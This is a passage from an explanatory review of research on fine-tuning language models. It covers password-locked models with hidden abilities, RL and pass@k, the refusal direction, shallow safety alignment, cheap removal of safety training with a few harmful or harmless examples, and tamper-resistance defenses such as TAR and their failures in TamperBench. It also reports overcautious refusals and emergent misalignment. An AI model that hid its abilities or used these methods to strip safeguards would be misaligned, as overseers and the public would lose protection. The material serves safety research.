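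Ye, Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 problems. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pretraining data contained a smaller amount of good material on mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the older model scored 10.0% on the AIME and the newer one 57.1%. The two models also differed in post-training, so this isn't a perfect control, but it shows that the 817 examples were not enough by themselves.

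In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute a developer would need to match the improvement from techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompting and tool use. They called this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score to that of a model trained with five times the compute. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

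Later fine-tuning runs vary more widely in size relative to pretraining. The $21 run was about 0.0003% of the estimated pretraining cost, while DeepSeek's $294,000 of RL for R1 was about 5% of the cost of its base model. Lin and colleagues' Wikipedia training added about 7% to the training compute of an 8-billion-parameter model and took it past Llama 3.1 405B on factual questions. Meta had used roughly 50 times as much compute to train the larger model as was used to pretrain the smaller one. Such gains apply only to the test in question, whereas 50 times the pretraining compute would have improved the small model at much more than recalling facts.

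### Models with a password

Quick learning alone can't show that a model already had an ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by using models whose abilities they had hidden. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning would reveal a dangerous ability that a model failed to show in a safety test.

Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models on good answers, without the password, and counted how many answers it took to recover the hidden ability. The models' scores with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

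For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of working. Training on one kind of problem also improved performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

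The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When a weaker model wrote the answers, the locked model surpassed it but stayed below its own hidden performance, however many examples it received. A disappointing score after fine-tuning can therefore result from poor demonstrations rather than a missing ability. RL recovered most of the hidden performance without good demonstrations, as long as the model's first attempts were good enough for it to learn from.

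An artificial lock may be easier to undo than whatever keeps a model from using an ability it has never shown. Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks by fine-tuning, although they found broadly similar results in small models locked from the start of training on a toy task. Still, recovering these known abilities took between one and a few hundred examples, while 10,000 steps did not close the known gap in *Deep Ignorance*. This contrast is better evidence for the distinction between elicitation and acquisition than any benchmark score alone.

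In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) looked for a test that works when nobody knows in advance what a model can do. They trained one list of numbers for each layer of a model and added the same list to that layer's output for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. Since the addition is the same for every question, the frozen model must do all the computation that distinguishes one question from another.

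Gröger and colleagues also taught the models arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have contained, such as a made-up lookup table. They then kept only the part of the LoRA updates that was the same for every input. This part preserved 92% of the improvement on simple operations the models could already perform, such as repeating the last word of a text, but only 74% on the arbitrary rules. That difference is too small to show, in an individual case, whether the model already had the ability. A constant addition could even store a lookup table, so a small update doesn't prove that the model had the ability beforehand. They therefore also check whether the improvement extends to inputs that weren't in the training data.

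### One attempt or two hundred

The longest-running dispute about elicitation concerns RL. Because RL rewards answers that the model produces itself, it might only make the model's occasional successes more frequent. Researchers investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

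pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B never. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 6% and the trained model 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B, for an average of about 93%, while the trained model averages 50%. RL has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

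In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. Models trained with RL solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one university-level science and mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that current RL methods make a model find correct answers more efficiently but don't add new ways of reasoning, which training on a stronger model's answers, as in *s1*, could do.

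Lucky guesses may inflate the base models' AIME scores on this measure, but they can't explain the whole pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. The same crossover also appeared on programming tests, which a guess has almost no chance of passing.

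Other researchers have reported the opposite result from longer or more elaborate training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The improvement was largest where the original model had been weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of solvable problems still shrank. Yiyou Sun and colleagues trained a model on invented programming problems that the base model never solved. Ordinary RL had no correct solutions to reward, but training that first gave partial credit eventually produced nearly perfect scores.

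*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used pass@k to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning (RL). This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher supplied new ideas, the result is compatible with the view that RL alone mostly strengthens ideas the model already has.

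In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens in an answer account for the improvement from reinforcement learning (RL). RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start every answer with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

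The base model could evidently carry out most of each solution if it was steered at a few points. But inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit, and neither did using the base model's own top choice at the same points. Knowing which step to take next is a large part of mathematical skill, so researchers could reasonably say that RL had taught those few decisions. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model alone, which fits the finding that RL narrows a model's range.

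In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described it as an open question whether reinforcement learning (RL) can give a model new abilities. The evidence about cheap training is more consistent. Short runs that rewarded only correct final answers mostly made the model better at problems it could already solve occasionally. The clearest cases of new ability involved thousands of steps, partial credit or a teacher, all of which cost extra. Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what the largest developers' much longer RL runs can add.

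### Whether the ability is already there

These results contradict the rule about dispositions and capabilities. A model that scores 57% on the AIME instead of 17% is more capable by ordinary standards, and the change cost about as much as removing a model's refusals. A better test is whether the base model already has the ability. If so, a small dataset can be enough to change either a disposition or a capability. Otherwise, the trainer has to supply what is missing, as with the unknown facts that Gekhman and colleagues taught one by one.

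Whether a model has an ability is often a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts has the ability in some sense, but nobody could rely on it. Making that success dependable can matter a lot, especially in long tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes without an error in about 1% of tries, compared with 36% if it gets each step right 95% of the time. Elicitation alone could therefore make a model useful for a job it almost never completed before.

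Je and Raffel found that a model's starting score is a poor guide to how many examples a task needs, so a trainer can't use it to tell which situation they are in. Sampling many answers from the model, as in the pass@k tests, is a cheap first check before paying for data.

The cost of teaching a model a skill by fine-tuning also depends on when it is done, as the difference between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 shows. As developers put more into pretraining, fine-tuning can bring out skills that would have been expensive to teach an earlier model, and the person doing the fine-tuning doesn't pay for the extra pretraining.

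## Why few examples can be enough

Even if a model already has an ability, it isn't obvious why ten or a thousand examples can bring it out of a network with billions of weights. To find out, researchers have studied the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer produces as the model processes a token. They can compare these before and after fine-tuning, or alter them while the model runs and see how the answer changes.

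### One push for every input

Gröger and colleagues, who matched LoRA by adding one fixed list of numbers to each layer, began by measuring what LoRA does to hidden states. Let h(x) be the hidden state that the original model produces at some layer for input x, and h′(x) the one the fine-tuned model produces. The change has two parts:

h′(x) − h(x) = m + v(x)

Here m is the average change over all inputs, so it is the same for every input. The remainder, v(x), varies with the input and averages to zero. Suppose there are only two inputs, and fine-tuning changes the hidden state by (2, 1) for one and by (2, −1) for the other. Then m is (2, 0), and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The average squared length of the change is 5, of which m accounts for 4, or 80%.

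In 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, the shared part accounted for 83% of the change on 17 question-answering and classification tasks. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a LoRA update with random weights pushed different inputs in much the same direction. This is probably because the inputs' hidden states already have a lot in common.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced what LoRA added for each input with its average across inputs, then tested the model on new inputs. They also did the reverse, removing the average and keeping the rest. The table gives the share of LoRA's improvement that remained.

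| What LoRA had trained | Example | Shared part only | Shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | Science questions | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | Answering as a pirate | 88% | 33% |
| 3 simple transformations | Repeating the last word of a text | 92% | 57% |
| 2 arbitrary rules | A made-up lookup table | 74% | 26% |

The original model must still find the last word of each text, and the constant push only makes it give that word as its answer. On the 17 tasks, removing the constant push still left 61% of the improvement, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. A constant push is enough for most of the improvement on those tasks, but LoRA doesn't depend on it entirely.

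Worked examples in a prompt shifted the hidden states, on average, in a direction nearly at right angles to LoRA's shift, and this average shift preserved less of the improvement. Prompting and fine-tuning can produce similar behavior through different internal changes, which is one reason a failed prompt is poor evidence that fine-tuning will fail.

### From eight examples to eighty

Gröger and colleagues measured how many examples it takes to find such a push, but only in four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained one vector per layer on 8, 32 or 80 examples and scored the model on 200 new ones. Training on 32 examples gave 83% of the improvement from 80 examples on traits and 92% on transformations. Training on eight gave 59% and 68%. Results varied widely between models. With eight examples of a trait, one model got 30% of the improvement and another got 72%. Because the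 comparison stops at 80 examples, it doesn't show how much a larger set would add.

LoRA kept 71% of its improvement on traits with eight examples, although it trains about 200 times as many numbers as the vectors do, so having few numbers to train can't be the main reason that few examples are enough. A better explanation is that the examples are consistent with one another. Averaging three sets of vectors, each trained on eight different examples of a trait, cancels out what is specific to each set and keeps what they share. The average kept 59% of the full improvement, compared with 47% for a single set.

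Random differences between examples can average out quickly. Suppose every example pushes the weights one unit in a common direction and three units in a random one. The average of n examples has a common push of 1, but its random part shrinks to 3/√n. The two are equal after nine examples, and after 100 the random part is 0.3. Je and Raffel use the same idea to predict how much data a task needs, by checking whether examples push the weights in similar directions.

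The arbitrary rules are important because their examples have much less in common. One rule assigned an unrelated word to each of the 26 letters, and the model had to answer with the word for the first letter of the prompt. Learning the word for A doesn't help with B. Because the table is made up, correct answers can be credited to fine-tuning without the usual doubt about whether the model had already seen something similar. After training on eight letters, the models correctly answered 28% of new prompts that began with those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with the other 18. With LoRA, the scores were 48% and 0%. Eight examples were enough for a trait to spread to new prompts, but each entry in the table needed its own example, as did the unknown facts in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues.

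The table also shows that a simple change can take many examples to find. One vector per layer could store about 200 entries of a larger table, but the trainer still had to supply every entry. Describing the finished change as a constant push therefore doesn't explain why few examples were enough to produce it.

### What pretraining has to supply first

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to find out when a model becomes easy to change by fine-tuning. After 9 billion tokens, the added vectors raised text-classification accuracy from 57% to 86%. They did not improve the model's score on science questions, which was still no better than always giving the most common answer. By 449 billion tokens, fine-tuning improved the science scores too. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 because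 all the checkpoints come from the pretraining of one model.

Another result from the same model complicates the explanation. The researchers trained it to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems, such as Thai, using 160 questions for each. After the model's first 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA worked for at least 40 of the 42, but its shared part alone worked for none, and vectors trained from scratch worked for only seven or eight. After 105 billion tokens, the shared part alone worked for 37 to 40. The early model therefore learned from 160 questions without relying on a constant push. The test checked only which script the answers used, so the answers may not have made sense.

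The same team tried to predict, before any fine-tuning, which rules a constant push could bring out. They wrote six rules that assign one of three answers to a list of invented words, then checked whether a simple linear formula could recover the right answer from the original model's hidden states. In four small models, the push never brought out a rule for which the formula failed. The formula worked for the number of words, for example, but not for the number of vowels. With the push, the models scored 36% to 40% on vowels after 10,000 examples, where guessing would score 33%. A large LoRA update reached 55% in one model, so it could add something that the push could not. The formula either clearly worked or failed completely on each of the six rules, so the experiment can't show how well the method would predict an ability that is only partly present.

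### How much information a dataset supplies

Another argument sets a ceiling on what training can teach. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines argued that supervised training supplies far more information per example than RL, where a whole attempt earns only one score. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt was right or wrong supplies on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

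bits. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, and zero when it always fails. Suppose a model has to memorize a random number between 1 and 1,000. Showing it the answer supplies about 10 bits, while marking its first guess right or wrong supplies about 0.01. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, reports that 60 training runs on memorization problems of this kind bore out the predicted gap.

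Each bit also costs more in RL. The post *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, expresses this as a product:

bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample

RL does badly on the first term because the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a score. It does badly on the second term for most of training.

In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, marking about 90,000 answers right or wrong supplied at most about 90,000 bits of information, or 11 kilobytes. That is too little to teach mathematics from scratch, and the 13 trained numbers were too few to store it. But whether to comply with harmful requests is close to a single yes-or-no choice, so even RL on one prompt can supply enough information to change it.

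The ceiling explains why some changes need many examples, but not why a few are enough for others. The 265 texts that Yang, Band and colleagues used contained every fact in the test, yet training on them directly didn't help. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) raises the opposite puzzle of why RL has worked so well if it supplies so little information. One possible answer is that a few bits can change a model's behavior a lot when they select among abilities it already has.

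### Refusal and a single direction

Researchers have studied refusal more than any other disposition. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the hidden state that controlled refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the hidden state's numbers. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous.

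The intervention worked both ways, so the direction must help cause refusals, not just accompany them. If a single quantity largely determines whether a model refuses, fine-tuning has to shift only that quantity, and every example of compliance should push it the same way. But Arditi and colleagues altered the models directly, so they did not show that fine-tuning works this way. Some models also had other protection. With the direction erased, Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model complied with 80% of harmful requests when it had no standing instructions, but with only 23% when given Meta's default safety instructions.

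Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2025. In one, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. In the other, Zhao and colleagues separated the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request was unsafe or because it was unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, so models do seem to have something like a general control for refusal.

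### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned that, in ordinary text, someone who begins by refusing seldom goes on to comply.

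Safety training can therefore succeed on most tests by changing only the opening of an answer, and the usual methods do little to change the rest. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. RL scores only the answers a model produces, so once these all begin with a refusal, it hardly ever penalizes what the model would have written after a different opening.

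The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples and found that the first few tokens of its answers changed most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two training steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. If safety training mainly sets the opening words, that would help explain why so few steps can undo it.

A similar pattern appears outside safety. Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA kept 83% of its improvement when it was active only while the model processed the input, and 12% when it was active only while the model generated the answer. The computation that processes the end of the input also produces the first token of the answer. We would expect both results if fine-tuning mostly determines how an answer starts and the original model continues it from there.

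The model's internal recognition of harm is less shallow than its refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the hidden states for harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart as the answer gets longer, although the difference is clear only at formatting tokens, such as those that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Shallow refusals aren't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

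### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a more general theory, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, since the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store that text. Adding a little new data worsens the model's fit to the older datasets, and by their derivation the damage is inversely proportional to each dataset's size:

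size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If a model had 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, a small disturbance would damage its fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The researchers tested two predictions of the theory. First, a model should return to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one. They saved versions of several models during fine-tuning and trained each version to imitate an earlier or a later one. Going back produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although in two the difference was less than 0.001. Second, models with more safety training should lose their safe behavior faster. Models trained on more safe examples, up to 10,000, were safer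 at first, but their scores fell more sharply when the researchers trained them on a small number of unsafe ones. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness. It also treats the model as having learned all its data together, but developers do safety training after pretraining. The experiments support a tendency to revert but don't establish the exact proportion.

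### A fragile route from recognition to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, proposed that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact and disrupts the late step that turns recognition into refusal. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until neither produced any harmful answers on their test. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless examples, the models answered between 60% and 86% of the harmful requests.

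Several measurements support this explanation. After the harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew larger. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase, without any training, reduced harmful answers from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama and from 86% to 35% in another. The extra safety training had made refusals much less sensitive to small weight changes across most of the model. In part of the last layer, the harmless fine-tuning then increased the sensitivity of refusals about 11-fold and that of answers to science questions 1.2-fold.

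Another of their tests is weak evidence of where the damage occurred. Copying the last layer's hidden state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. But that hidden state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever the damage was.

After training on the 100 examples, the standard version of Llama also fell from 69% to 55% on a general-knowledge test, so the training affected more than refusals. The training method made a large difference to harmful answers. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 examples did not increase that version's harmful answers, and 5,000 raised them from 6% to 45%.

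Even if refusals depend on a narrow route, it may be hard to find in the weights and protect. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separate region for safety in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. The directions in which safety training had changed a model's weights most had a large effect on its behavior in general. Keeping the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along these directions preserved more of what the model had learned, whether mathematics or harmful answers. Removing that part from an update trained on a mixture of the two weakened both effects. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reports that searches for a safety region don't converge on the same one when they use different datasets.

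Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping hidden states, which seems to contradict the finding that a single direction controls refusal. Both findings could be right. A measure that compares many directions at once will hardly detect a difference along one of them, even if that direction determines whether the model refuses. Refusal could likewise depend on a narrow mechanism that shares its weights with everything else the model does.

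### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations differ most clearly on how much data it should take to restore refusals. If safety training is fragile mainly because models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, restoring refusals should take more data than removing them, because it moves the model away from that behavior. If fine-tuning only disrupts the process that leads to refusal, or shifts the model in a way that further training can reverse, restoring refusals should take about as little data as removing them. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to eliminate the harmful answers caused by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000.

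This counts against a strong version of elasticity, but the comparison favors repair, because the safety examples taught refusal directly, whereas the harmless ones weakened it as a side effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also needed only 10 examples when they chose them to cause harm. A model that gives no harmful replies may also be refusing too much, as Bianchi and colleagues' models did.

Losing a refusal direction or a refusal phrase can't explain emergent misalignment, which appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. Elasticity doesn't predict it well either, because a base model doesn't normally give malicious advice. A better explanation may be that fine-tuning pushes the model toward a kind of character it learned in pretraining. That would also explain why about 140 good examples were enough to reverse most of the effect.

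The explanations also lead to different predictions about larger models. Ji and colleagues expect larger models with more pretraining to lose safety training faster, which agrees with FAR.AI's finding that larger models could be more vulnerable to some fine-tuning attacks. But if refusals are fragile because safety training changes only the opening words of a response, a large model with deeper safety training could be harder to alter than a small one without it. The experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models can't show which prediction is right.

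A stronger test is to change the supposed cause and see whether fine-tuning becomes less effective. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this by limiting how far fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. The models kept more of their safety training, which is evidence that changes to those tokens help cause its loss. The limit works only if the person fine-tuning the model agrees to apply it or the company running the training imposes it.

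## Defenses meant to raise the price, and what happens to released models

Developers had not designed the safety training in most of these models to survive fine-tuning. Removing it may therefore be cheap because of how developers build safeguards today, in which case better methods could raise the price. Or the low price may result from how language models learn, and no safeguard stored in the weights would last long once someone else can train them. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses, and other teams have tried to break them.

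### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defense is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, then trains it against attacks. In each round, software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how much of the dangerous knowledge or behavior has come back. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The team ran 750 rounds to protect against the return of dangerous knowledge, using a variety of simulated attacks. Training minimizes the sum

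a × (danger remaining after the attack) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where a and b set the importance of each goal. Without the second term, the software could succeed by filling the model with noise, which would make it safe and useless.

How the researchers measured danger made a large difference. When they tried to make the attacker's training error as high as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. Making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token of a dangerous text worked better, and eventually held back the attacker through all 64 steps.

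The team tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing would score 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% and the defended one 28.1%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the defended model averaged 35.2%. A model with an earlier safeguard rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also damaged the model's other knowledge. Scores on unrelated exam questions fell by 10.6 points, averaged across the three hazardous subjects the team tried to protect.

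TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful test prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the defended model and 72.5% of the time against one with ordinary refusal training.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR could withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, then lowered the claim to hundreds of steps in a revised version of their paper. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) independently tested TAR and a similar defense, changing only small details of the original tests. Putting the same training examples in a different random order was sometimes enough to defeat either defense.

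In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a model protected with TAR using five training settings. With four of them, accuracy on the hazardous questions rose back above 60% within an average of 66 to 126 steps. With the fifth, accuracy had barely changed after 510 steps. An earlier defense that Rosati helped design lasted only 30 to 40 steps with the same four settings.

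Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in their review. Papers that introduce a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps at best. The gap looks larger than it is because one figure counts examples and the other counts steps. At 32 examples per step, one pass over 10,000 examples takes only about 310 steps. TAR's first claim was in steps, so it can be compared directly with the later tests.

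The table converts these results into the cost of chip time at 26 cents per 100 steps, the estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. The actual cost depends on how much text each step processes.

| Claim or test | Fine-tuning withstood | Cost of that much fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First claim for TAR | 5,000 steps | $13 |
| Revised claim for TAR | Hundreds of steps | $1.30 for 500 |
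| TAR, tested by Rosati and colleagues | 66 to 126 steps at four of five settings | $0.17 to $0.33 |
| Best independently confirmed result, according to Casper and colleagues | Several hundred steps | About $1 |

Even if the first claim had held up, removing the safeguard would have cost about $13 in chip time. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which have the most durable safeguard so far, withstood fine-tuning that cost $26 in chip time. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so a defense can only make removal harder. They also question whether running thousands of steps or finding training data would be much of a burden.

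Developers have seldom stated exactly which attacks a language model's defense withstands. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that they do so, as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15 has held out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. The safe can still be opened, but the rating is useful because buyers can tell how much effort that takes.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

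Defenses are hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and scoring. Hossain and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench* to test them all the same way. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with added defenses.

The team tampered with every model in nine ways. Six trained the model on harmful data, two on harmless data, and one altered its internal calculations while it ran, without changing the weights. Software tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and method, for a total of 7,560 trials. The researchers reported the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, which measures how specific and convincing harmful answers are on a scale from 0 to 1.

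A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This rule excluded models that complied with every request but had become incompetent. Without it, the highest harm score for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would have come from a trial that cut its general score from 59% to 18%.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. A model that answered every harmful request and earned 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness would score 0.75. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Averaged over all the models, the six kinds of training on harmful data scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so success didn't depend on one particular method. Harmless data also raised the scores, though by less.

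Additional training by the developer had no consistent effect on how harmful models were after tampering. Qwen3 assistants were somewhat less harmful than their base models, while Llama 3 assistants were slightly more harmful than theirs. The tampered Llama assistants refused about as often as their tampered base models but seem to have written better answers, so training that makes a model a better assistant can also make it more useful to an attacker.

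Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on larger models, with 30 trials for each pairing. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter one. They tried a second kind of tampering on only one of the larger models, Qwen3, where it scored 0.88, almost the same as on the smaller Qwen3. The larger models were no more resistant in these tests, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

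The best of 40 trials shows the worst case, which is what a persistent attacker could achieve, and is little guide to what a typical first attempt would do. Picking the highest score also favors lucky ones. The averages across kinds of tampering have the same limitation, because each score being averaged is already the best of 40.

The price of such a result has to include the search. If each trial cost 50 cents, Volkov's upper figure for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, 40 trials would cost $20 and all 360 trials for one model $180, plus the cost of scoring the answers. The full search would still be cheap, but it would cost hundreds of times as much as a single run.

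### How the defended models did

The defenses made little difference to these worst cases. The undefended Llama 3 8B assistant had a worst-case score of 0.88. TAR reduced this the most, to 0.76, but the model defended with it was already much weaker before any tampering, scoring about 18% on the general test compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested form, and the rest came from wrong answers.

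Another defense, CRL, left general ability intact and reduced the average harm caused by fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26. It had almost no effect against fine-tuning on harmful data, but it could still help a business that wants to adapt a model without accidentally weakening its refusals.

The researchers then applied seven defenses themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. Four changed the average score after harmful tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two assistants. Two others reduced the Llama models' general scores to between 7% and 9%, about the level of guessing, but the models still scored at least 0.70 for harm. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

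Many of these defenses were designed for milder attacks, so the team also tested a milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They adjusted two defenses specifically to counter it. One of these defenses then cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on the Qwen3 model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. Against full-strength fine-tuning, neither defense kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models.

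Some defenses against fine-tuning also fail against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

### A limit on slowing down training

Rosati and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt defenses that work by making training slow. If the error curves sharply as the weights change, a large training step overshoots, so the largest safe step is about 1/L, where L measures the sharpest curvature. Even under favorable conditions, the number of steps needed grows with the square root of L. A developer can therefore slow an attacker by making L very large, provided the model's answers stay the same.

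This is possible because different weights can produce identical outputs. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, 1 and 3. Replacing them with 0.001 and 3,000 leaves every output unchanged because their product is the same. But a small change to the first weight now changes the output 1,000 times as much as before. The sharpest curvature rises almost a million-fold, and training needs roughly 1,000 times as many steps. Rosati and colleagues built a defense on this principle that takes less than 15 seconds to apply to a 20-billion-parameter model.

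They also proved that an attacker who understands such a defense can undo it at a cost proportional to the model's size. The cost of fine-tuning grows the same way, so these defenses wouldn't become relatively stronger as models get larger. The defenses could still protect against accidental damage and against attackers who don't know how they work.

The proof doesn't cover some safeguards, such as filtering the pretraining data. But when a model still has the ability a safeguard is meant to block, better training has not yet made the safeguard much more expensive to remove.

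### Modified models in public

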